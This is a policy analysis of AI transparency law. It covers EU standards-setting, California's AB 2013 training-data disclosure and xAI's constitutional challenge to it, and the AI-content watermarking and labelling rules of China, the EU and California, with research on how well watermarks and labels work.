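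The finished text doesn't show how the committee arrived at it. Smith, who has built a public website to track the standards, writes that getting a clear picture of the work used to require insider access to meetings or piecing together minutes and draft work programmes. Records of who proposed and who opposed a clause would also help settle whether industry weakened the drafts. Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, took up the issue on 27 November 2026. Her office's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announces her request to the Commission. The Ombudsman can't force the Commission to act, but the Commission can set conditions for the standards bodies when it renews its request for standards.

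## Training-data disclosure: trade secrets and compelled speech

Europe has required AI developers to describe their training data, the text, images and other material a model learns from, since August 2025, and California has had a similar rule since January 2026. Artists want to know whether a company copied their work, and researchers want to know what a model has already seen. But a public summary that informs them also informs rivals, who want to know where to get the same data. Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, is asking the federal courts to block California's law, arguing that it takes the company's property, compels it to speak and is too vague to follow.

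### The two summaries, field by field

California's AB 2013 applies to anyone who builds or substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use in the state, including small companies and developers of free systems. It covers releases since January 2022. The developer must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets on its website. The summary must address 12 topics, which *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) reproduces. The European Commission issued a template in July 2025 for the summary that the AI Act requires for general-purpose models.

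| Field | California's AB 2013 | The EU template |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Sources or owners of the datasets | Names of large public datasets; the top 10% of scraped web domains, by amount of content (less for small companies) |
| Size | Number of data points, in ranges if the developer prefers | One of three very broad ranges for each type of content |
| Copyright | Whether the data include protected works or are entirely in the public domain | How the developer respects rights holders' opt-outs from data mining |
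| Licences | Whether the developer bought or licensed the data | Whether it licensed data from rights holders |
| Personal data | Whether the data include personal or aggregate consumer information | Whether it used data from its own users |
| Processing | Any cleaning or modification, and the reason | Steps to remove illegal content |
| Dates | Collection period and first use | Collection period for scraped data; latest date of collection overall |
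| Synthetic data (material a model generated) | Whether the developer used it | The same, plus the models that produced it, if they are on the market |
| Purpose | How the datasets serve the system's purpose | No equivalent |

California asks about more subjects but lets developers choose the format and level of detail. The EU template has fixed fields, and its list of web domains is the most specific item in either summary.

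*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes what two companies published in California. OpenAI groups the data for all its systems under broad headings: public material, data from partnerships, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. OpenAI says collection began around 2018. xAI also names broad groups, such as public internet data and third-party material, in a document whose title, *xAI Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, doesn't mention training data.

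A photographer who reads OpenAI's summary learns that the company used public material, which she probably already assumed. Under the EU template, OpenAI would also have to list domains. If its crawler had collected content from two million domains, the list would have 200,000 entries. A large photo-sharing site would probably be on it, but the photographer's small website probably wouldn't, and the list wouldn't identify individual pictures.

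Researchers would gain more from the European version. Once they know a public dataset's name, they can download it and search it for questions from a test that the model later passed. California's collection dates help a little, since a model can't have learned from a test written after collection ended. Ordinary users can find out from either summary whether the company trains on its customers' data.

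### When publication takes property

Information is a trade secret under California and federal law if it has economic value because others don't know it, and if its owner has made reasonable efforts to keep it secret. *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) claims this protection for the sources and sizes of xAI's datasets and its methods of cleaning them. xAI argues, for example, that many developers might train on legal data from court websites, but one that finds a less obvious source has an advantage until its rivals learn of it. xAI also says it protects this information by making employees sign confidentiality terms and giving them access only to the datasets they need, for a limited time.

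The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court applied this to trade secrets. Monsanto had given the federal government test data on pesticides, and a newer law allowed officials to disclose it. The Court held that disclosure could be a taking if Monsanto had submitted the data while the law promised confidentiality, but not if it had submitted the data after the law changed, because by then the company knew officials could disclose it.

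xAI makes the argument in two ways. The first treats publication as a taking in itself, like a law that lets strangers walk onto private land, because a secret that everybody may read is no longer worth anything as a secret. The second uses a balancing test from *Penn Central* (1978), which weighs the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the character of what the government did. xAI says it began investing in early 2023, before anyone had introduced AB 2013, and that the law gives it no way to mark information as confidential.

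The timing of AB 2013 helps xAI less than the company suggests. The governor signed the bill in September 2024, and xAI released Grok-3 and Grok-4 in 2025. Under the reasoning in *Monsanto*, xAI has a fair complaint about Grok-1 and Grok-2, but it knew the terms when it released the later models. It could reply that Monsanto received a government licence in return for its data, while California only gives xAI permission to keep doing what it was already doing.

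xAI also has a useful precedent about tobacco. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law under which the state could have published the ingredients of each cigarette brand. Supporters of AB 2013 often compare it to an ingredient label, so that decision is awkward for them, although a "high-level summary" reveals much less than a full list of additives.

According to Popular AI, California answers that xAI hasn't identified any secret it would have to publish. xAI's own conduct supports the state on this point, since the company posted a limited summary as a precaution and told the court that the summary revealed no trade secrets. xAI mainly fears that California will decide the summary is not detailed enough and demand more, which the state had not done when xAI sued.

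### Three tests for compelled speech

The First Amendment protects the right of speakers, including companies, to choose what to say and what to leave out. How much a state may force a company to publish depends on which of three tests a judge applies. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes these tests.

| Test | When it applies | What the state must show |
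|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most laws that dictate the content of speech | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law; few laws survive |
| *Central Hudson*, or intermediate scrutiny | Commercial speech | A substantial interest, which the law directly advances without going further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | Purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech | A reasonable link to a substantial interest, and no undue burden; most laws survive |

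Courts used to apply the lenient *Zauderer* test to most factual disclosures by businesses. This became less certain in 2018, when the Supreme Court refused to apply it to notices that California required in crisis pregnancy centres, because abortion was far from an "uncontroversial" topic.

The closest precedent for AI companies is a suit by another Musk business, X Corp., which owns the platform X, against a California law that made social media companies report on how they moderated content. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, applied strict scrutiny and blocked the reporting duty. The judges suggested that a state could require a company to publish its existing policies. But California had also made companies address categories chosen by the state, including hate speech, racism and misinformation, which the court called "intensely debated and politically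 fraught topics".

Disclosure laws can also fail for reasons other than political controversy. The same court blocked a law that made online services report on the risks their products posed to children, because it required companies to give opinions on what was harmful. Courts have also rejected cancer warnings for the food chemical acrylamide and the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the danger. But the Ninth Circuit upheld a city's rule that phone shops warn customers about federal radiation guidelines.

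### xAI's suit against AB 2013

xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect, and asked for a preliminary injunction, an order stopping enforcement while the case continues. Besides the takings claim, it argued that AB 2013 deserves strict scrutiny because the law dictates content and favours some viewpoints. Its evidence for the second point was that the law exempts systems for security, aircraft and national defence, and that a legislative analysis mentioned data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases". xAI also called the law unconstitutionally vague. It said it could not tell whether a high-level summary should be 100 words or 100 pages.

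On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request for an injunction. On the property question, he accepted that details of a dataset could be a trade secret but found xAI's claims too abstract, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes him criticizing the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

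Bernal treated the summary as commercial speech because it helps people compare products. Someone with a medical question, for example, might want to know whether a model had learned from medical data. He rejected the argument about bias because the phrase it relied on came from a labour federation that supported the bill, not from a legislator or the bill's text. The vagueness claim also failed at this stage. Bernal wrote that "high-level summary" was not "the picture of clarity", but that a precise list followed it.

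Although Bernal ruled for California, he saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. He was inclined to see the disclosures as factual and uncontroversial, but he applied the stricter *Central Hudson* test because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. Under that test, xAI might win if evidence shows that the summaries are of little use to consumers or that California demanded more than it needed.

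xAI appealed. MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026) reports its argument that California had offered no interest beyond "consumer curiosity", which isn't enough. Attorney General Rob Bonta answered in July that important facts about a product are "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). In a brief supporting the state, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) and 28 scholars and groups asked for the *Zauderer* test and called the summary the "functional equivalent of an ingredient label".

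The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026. Popular AI reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. That question is hard to answer because the law describes its list of required disclosures as incomplete. The court had not published a decision by 28 November. AB 2013 remains in force, the trial court has paused its proceedings, and no court has made a final ruling on any of xAI's claims.

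A drug-pricing case could settle the law before this one does. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law that makes drug companies report on their prices. The industry has asked the Supreme Court to review that decision, and SCOTUSblog's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O’Day* lists the two questions it raises: when a reporting duty gets intermediate scrutiny, and whether companies in highly regulated industries can expect to keep trade secrets. On 22 June 2026 the Court invited the federal government's opinion. Morgan (2026), in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*, reads the invitation as a sign of interest in the case. AI is much less regulated than medicine, so even if Oregon wins, California may need a different argument about what AI companies can expect to keep secret.

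### Drafting a rule that survives

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgements, connect those facts to a product people use, and avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a disputed issue. Most of AB 2013 fits this advice because it asks for facts, such as when data was collected and whether it was licensed. The requirement to describe how each dataset serves the system's purpose is the weakest, because it requires the company to explain its reasoning and comes closest to revealing a trade secret.

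The litigation suggests further precautions. A closed list of topics would answer Judge Forrest's question. Applying the law only to future models would weaken the argument about expectations, and a procedure for claiming confidentiality would weaken it further. A legislature should also state its purpose in the statute, so that a judge doesn't have to look for it in a supporter's letter.

Safety disclosures are more exposed to compelled-speech challenges than training-data summaries are. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad ruling on speech could threaten California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and that a ruling on trade secrets or vagueness would probably harm them less. SB 53 already allows companies to redact trade secrets.

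A duty to publish a safety framework should be easier to defend than a duty to summarize catastrophic risk assessments. Publishing a framework resembles publishing an existing policy, which the Ninth Circuit seemed to accept in X Corp.'s case. To summarize its risk assessments, a company has to give its opinion on whether its product might cause a catastrophe as the state defines it. A court that found acrylamide warnings too controversial could say the same of statements about AI catastrophe, on which experts disagree at least as much. A state could reduce this legal risk by requiring only test results and the method behind them, and leaving any conclusion to the reader.

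The lawyers supporting California expect the state to win. But even intermediate scrutiny would give developers a stronger basis for suing, and an injunction could suspend a disclosure law for years while models keep changing.

### Three fallacies

A disclosure requirement that survives in court may still not be useful. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that lawmakers make three mistakes when they require companies to disclose training data. They ask for information that can't achieve their aims, assume that companies will report it accurately, and assume that publication will change what companies do.

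The paper calls the first mistake the specification gap. It distinguishes describing data from providing access to it, and divides access into three levels: searching the dataset to check whether it includes a particular work, seeing a sample, and seeing the whole dataset. Different aims need different levels, and neither of the two summaries provides any access.

| Aim | Least information that would serve it | AB 2013 | EU template |
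|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid products trained on personal data | A statement on personal data | Yes | Partly, for data from users |
| Find out whether a model learned from one's own work | A yes-or-no search for that work | No | No; at most, its web domain |
| Judge whether the data represent the population | A large random sample or the full dataset | No | No |
| Avoid products made with underpaid labour | Who labelled the data, and for what pay | No | No |

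AB 2013 therefore serves cautious consumers reasonably well but artists badly. The template is somewhat better for artists, who can at least learn from the description of opt-outs whether the company claims to respect them, but neither the law nor the template amounts to copyright protection.

The second mistake leads to the enforcement gap, which Shen and colleagues illustrate with US nutrition labels. Random checks in 1994 found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. From 1998 to 2008 the US food regulator won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Consumers can't sue under federal law, though competitors can, as when the juice maker POM Wonderful sued Coca-Cola over a pomegranate drink.

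Food is also easier to test than a model. A laboratory can measure the vitamins in a carton of juice, but nobody can reconstruct a dataset by prompting the model trained on it. A model may never repeat a line of a book it was trained on. It can also combine fragments into a word-for-word copy of a passage that wasn't in its training data.

Even a judge can struggle to find out what training data a company used. In a copyright case, Meta identified only nine magazine issues, spanning 17 years, as training material. The judge told Meta's lawyers that this "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*.

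Europe's disclosure rules carry much stronger penalties than California's. AB 2013 names no enforcement agency and sets no penalty, so the state would have to enforce it through its Unfair Competition Law, which allows up to $2,500 per violation. A developer that left out summaries for 20 models would face at most $50,000 if a court counted one violation per model. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, which would be €300 million for a company with sales of €10 billion. Shen and colleagues see no clear path to enforcement in California, but that is slightly too pessimistic, because the state's Justice Department has asked for money to monitor compliance.

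Publishing an honest summary can also cost a developer more than publishing none. A developer that admits to using copyrighted books gives the books' authors evidence for a lawsuit. Those authors would struggle to sue over a missing summary, because they would have to show that they lost money from the lack of disclosure rather than from the copying.

Finally, a disclosure changes companies' behaviour only if readers understand it, have another product to choose, and put enough pressure on the companies. If every good model learned from most of the web, consumers who dislike that have no alternative. Companies may also respond in ways that leave consumers worse off. After the United States required allergy labels to list sesame, some food makers added sesame to their products and declared it, because that was safer than promising its absence.

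xAI can use this criticism against California. If the summaries are too vague to help anyone, they don't "directly advance" the state's interest, as *Central Hudson* requires. More detail would make them useful but would strengthen the claim that the state is taking trade secrets. The best solution is probably the one that Shen and colleagues recommend for practical reasons: choose one aim, ask for the facts that serve it in a standard format, and expect journalists, academics and non-profits to interpret them for the public. Ordinary people can't assess a dataset, as xAI points out, but they can benefit from the work of people who can, just as investors who don't read company accounts benefit from analysts who do.

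### Filing in confidence

A state could also require developers to send the full details of their training data to a regulator and publish only an outline. This would remove most of the takings problem, since a trade secret keeps its value if officials don't disclose it. The regulator could check whether the outline was accurate, which no outsider can do now.

A confidential filing would still raise the compelled-speech problem, because the company would have to write a report it didn't want to write. The state also couldn't use its usual justification, that disclosure helps consumers choose, and would have to rely on another interest, such as enforcing privacy law.

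If only a regulator saw the filing, the public couldn't notice what officials miss. A regulator reading a list of 200,000 domains wouldn't recognise a pirate library that novelists know, or a forum whose members had asked the company to stay away. Copyright also depends on owners to enforce it, and they can't act on a filing they never see. At present, their main way to see the data is to sue before they know whether they have a claim, after which a judge may let them inspect it under a confidentiality order.

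A search service would be a better compromise. The developer or the regulator would keep the dataset private, and anyone could ask whether a particular book, photograph or web page was in it. No current policy requires this. It would be expensive, and engineers would have to decide what counts as a match when a work appears in translation, in paraphrase or only in part. Someone would also have to check the answers against the actual data. But the photographer could find out whether her work was in the dataset without xAI revealing a list of its sources to rivals.

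## Marking AI-generated content in China, the EU and California

Besides regulating training data, China, the EU and California require companies to identify pictures, sound, video and sometimes text as AI-generated. DLA Piper (2026) distinguishes the duty to mark content, which means embedding a signal that software can detect, from the duty to label it, which means adding a notice that people can see.

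### How the marks work

The simplest method is a label that people can see or hear, such as the words "AI-generated" in the corner of a picture or a spoken notice at the start of a recording.

Signed metadata is a record stored in the same file as the picture. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, and works in four steps:

1. The image generator computes a hash, a short code that changes if the picture changes.
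2. It writes a record containing the hash, the name of the tool and the time.
3. It signs the record with a secret key, and a certificate links that key to the company.
4. Anyone's software can later recompute the hash and check the signature. The check fails if somebody has altered the picture or the record.

A watermark is part of the content itself. In an image, the generator changes many pixels by amounts too small to see, in a pattern that a detector recognises.

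A text watermark works through the choice of words. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and often several tokens would do equally well. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday explain in *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) that a secret key determines which of these the model favours. The text reads normally, but a detector with the same key can count how often the favoured tokens appear.

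Suppose, for simplicity, that favoured tokens make up 50% of ordinary text and 55% of watermarked text. A 200-token passage would then contain, on average, 100 favoured tokens without the watermark and 110 with it. The count in ordinary passages typically varies by about 7, so a difference of 10 could easily be due to chance. In 2,000 tokens, the difference would be 100 and the typical variation only about 22, so chance would be an unlikely explanation.

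| Mark | Copying | Cropping or taking an extract | Re-encoding or editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible label | Survives | Lost if it was in the part cut off | Usually survives |
| Signed metadata | Survives if the whole file is copied, but not in a screenshot | Often lost, unless the editing software supports the standard | Often lost when a website converts an upload |
| Image watermark | Survives | Designed to survive moderate cropping | Designed to survive ordinary compression |
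| Text watermark | Survives | Survives if the extract is long enough | Largely survives light edits, but not translation or a complete rewrite |

C2PA makes tampering evident but can't keep the metadata attached to the file, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*. A picture without metadata may be a real photograph, a fake from a tool that doesn't use the standard, or a marked picture that lost its metadata. A company can still identify its outputs by storing a fingerprint of each one in a database and checking files against it, but it then has to keep a record of everything its users make.

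Nemecek and colleagues tested SynthID-Text, a text-watermarking method that Google has published, on two open models. They set the detector to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts, and it detected 39% of marked prose passages at 200 tokens and 56% to 59% at 400. On program code it did little better than chance, because code leaves the model fewer choices and the samples were short.

The watermark changed the quality of prose no more than an ordinary second run of the same model did. On code, the share of correct programs fell by 3.1 percentage points for one model and showed no measurable drop for the other.

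### Three laws, three kinds of specification

China's rules took effect first, on 1 September 2025. The European and Californian duties both began on 2 August 2026, although the EU gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply, according to the European Commission (2026).

| | China | EU | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes | Text, images, audio, video | Images, audio, video |
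| Who must act | Services that generate content, platforms that distribute it, app stores | Providers mark content; organisations using AI label deepfakes and some published text | Anyone who makes a generator that the public can use in the state; large platforms from 2027, camera makers from 2028 |
| Main exemptions | Visible label, if the user asks for a copy without it and accepts responsibility | Routine editing aids; no label on text that a person has reviewed and takes editorial responsibility for | Video games without user-made content; assistive technology until 2029 |
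| Penalty | Left to older laws | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately |

### China fixes the form of the label

China also began with a voluntary document, a practice guide on visible and hidden labels that a national standards committee published in August 2023 (Technology's Legal Edge, *China released new measures for labelling AI-generated and synthetic content*, 2025). In March 2025 the internet regulator issued binding Measures together with a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025 (Inside Privacy, *China releases new labeling requirements for AI-generated content*, 2025).

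The standard requires the text of a label on an image to be at least 5% as high as the image's shortest side, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance website. That is 50 pixels on an image of 1,000 by 1,500 pixels. An audio file can carry a spoken notice or the rhythm short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI".

SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, reports that companies must also embed metadata with the provider's identity and a code for the content. Platforms must check for this metadata and add their own warnings. Under the Measures, they mark content as AI-generated if the metadata identifies it as such, as possibly AI-generated if only the uploader says it is, and as suspected AI-generated if they find traces of AI themselves.

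The Measures forbid anyone from maliciously deleting or forging a label, or supplying tools to do so, according to Rahmat Lim's *China further regulates AI-generated content* (2025).

Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* describes the standard as a move from broad regulation to precise rules. An inspector can measure a label in seconds, but a label of the correct height in the corner of a picture complies even if viewers don't notice it or someone can easily crop it out.

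### The EU sets goals and leaves the means to a code

Article 50 of the AI Act requires marks that are "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", but it doesn't name a technique. The details are in the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), published on 10 June. As with the code for general-purpose models, following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance.

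For images, audio and video, the code requires both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, on the grounds that no single technique currently meets all four goals. IPTC (2026), which sets metadata standards for the news media, believes that only C2PA fits the code's description of signed metadata, although the code doesn't name it.

Plain text can't carry metadata, so the code requires only a watermark, which signatories must apply to any text longer than 200 tokens. At that length, the detector in Nemecek and colleagues' experiment missed about six in ten watermarked passages. A commercial system may do better, but according to the code itself, reliability may be lower. The code also allows companies to restrict their text detectors to verified experts.

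Organisations that use AI have a separate duty to label deepfakes and any AI-generated text published on matters of public interest. Content counts as a deepfake if a reasonable viewer might take it for something real, so according to DLA Piper, a depiction of a creature unknown to science does not need a label.

The European Commission (2026) lists 95 signatories of the code's section for providers. They include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Meta, which had refused to sign the code for general-purpose models. Midjourney, one of the best-known image generators, and xAI are not on the list. Enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they follow the code, according to the European Commission's *How to sign the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026).

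The duty had a visible effect within days. Anthropic disclosed in August that every Claude model released after the start date would watermark all its text, and that users could not switch this off. Nemecek and colleagues describe how users protested, fearing worse code and secret tracking. Users also complained that the watermark was too easy to remove and that it was impossible to avoid. Some reportedly cancelled their subscriptions.

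### California names the tools a company must offer

California passed its AI Transparency Act, SB 942, in 2024. The legislature postponed its effective date from January to August 2026, then rewrote it through SB 1000, which became law on 30 September, eight weeks after the Act took effect. The California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026) reports that the chairs of the group that drafted the EU's marking rules credit the Act with an "instrumental role" in their work.

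The current text, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, requires anyone who makes a generator available to the public in California to provide a free tool that lets people check whether that company's system created or altered a file. It also requires a hidden disclosure in each file, giving the company's name, the system and its version, the time, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. Cropping, resizing and colour changes don't count as alterations.

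The hidden disclosure must follow widely recognised industry standards and be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as technically feasible. C2PA metadata meets the first condition but is easily lost, so a careful company would probably add a watermark and use the same two layers as in Europe.

As first passed, the Act also required companies to offer users the option of a visible label. SB 1000 dropped that requirement, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). Californians who see a fake video in their feed may now not find out it is fake unless they suspect it and run the right tool. Platforms may fill part of this gap. From January 2027, the largest must detect whether content carries provenance data that meets the standards, under an amendment that GovBuddy's *AB 853* (2025) summarises.

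SB 1000 also removed the threshold of one million monthly users, so a student who runs a generator as a hobby now has the same duties as Google. The student can reduce the burden by directing people to another company's verification tool, if that tool can read the marks. The penalty doesn't vary with the provider's size. A single violation that lasted a year would cost 365 × $5,000, or about $1.8 million, which would ruin the student financially but have little effect on Google.

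### How many companies mark their output

Researchers had measured compliance before any of these duties applied. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025) examined 50 widely used image generators and found adequate watermarking in 19 (38%) and adequate deepfake labelling in only four (8%).

These figures are a baseline and can't show whether the new laws work. Nobody seems to have repeated the count since August 2026, or published an equivalent one for China. A repeat would be fairly cheap because researchers can make the test images themselves.

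A mark is also of little use if platforms discard or ignore it. In October 2025, the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with C2PA metadata to eight social media platforms. Only YouTube told viewers anything about the video's origin, and it put the notice in the description, where few people would look. The test used only one video, but the result suggests why China and California gave platforms their own duties.

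### What labels do to readers

Experiments suggest that labels are a rather crude way to help people judge what they see. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed news headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines with an AI label as less accurate and were less willing to share them, even when the headline was true or written by a person. The effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label. Participants apparently assumed that AI had written the whole story without supervision.

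An honest newspaper that uses AI to tidy up its headlines could therefore lose readers' trust by disclosing it. The EU's exemption for text under human editorial control avoids much of this problem. China's rules are more likely to cause it because they require labels on harmless and accurate content too.

Labels may also fail to make AI-written arguments less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a public policy. Some participants were told that AI had written it, some were told that a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. Most believed the label they saw, but the labels did not significantly affect how much the argument changed their minds.

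The two results are compatible. People can doubt a bare headline because of its source and still find a full argument convincing. Both experiments were short, and neither shows what happens once labels are everywhere. People might then come to trust anything without a label, which would help anyone who makes fakes with a tool that doesn't mark its output.

### Inspecting an output is easier than inspecting a risk

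Compliance with marking rules is easier to check than compliance with any duty to disclose safety risks. An inspector can generate 100 pictures with an image generator and count the marks, without asking the company for documents or access. Because AI made all 100, the inspector knows that every picture should be marked. Nobody has a comparable way to check a company's statement that its model is unlikely to help with a cyberattack. This explains how China could write a standard in pixels, while laws on safety frameworks let developers decide what the frameworks contain.

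The advantage is smaller for open models, which people can run on their own computers. Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content* explains that Article 50 applies to AI systems and not to the models inside them. Somebody who runs a downloaded model at home may have no provider to add the mark. The human rights group WITNESS (2026) asked for stronger requirements on open models while the EU's code was in draft. The final code encourages model makers to help the companies that build on their models. California will also bar hosting sites from knowingly offering generators that don't add the required disclosures, but this can't affect copies that people already have.

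Quality is also hard to define. A requirement that marks be "robust" doesn't specify what share must survive compression or how many false alarms are acceptable. Until recognised benchmarks exist, a company that wants to use a technique other than the two in the code can rely on its own documented tests, subject to review by the authorities. Nemecek and colleagues found that the available benchmarks use different text lengths, edits and error rates, so a watermark could pass one and fail another.

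Even a low rate of false alarms can affect many people. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of human writing would flag 10,000 out of every million people who wrote their own text. An essay may also carry the AI mark when a student wrote it and used a model only to polish it.

Each company's detector normally finds only that company's marks, so a journalist with a suspicious picture may have to try dozens of detectors. IPTC reports that signatories of the EU's code must fix this by 2 February 2027, either through a shared standard for sending queries to the right detector or through a public signpost in the content that names the detector.

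Even a shared detector would not resolve users' fear of secret tracking. SynthID-Text, as published, contains no information about the user, and Anthropic says its watermark can't identify anyone. But a company could give each customer a different key, then trace a text to that customer by checking which key matched. Outsiders could not discover this by testing the text. Nemecek and colleagues therefore want accredited auditors to inspect how companies manage their keys, a job no institution currently has.
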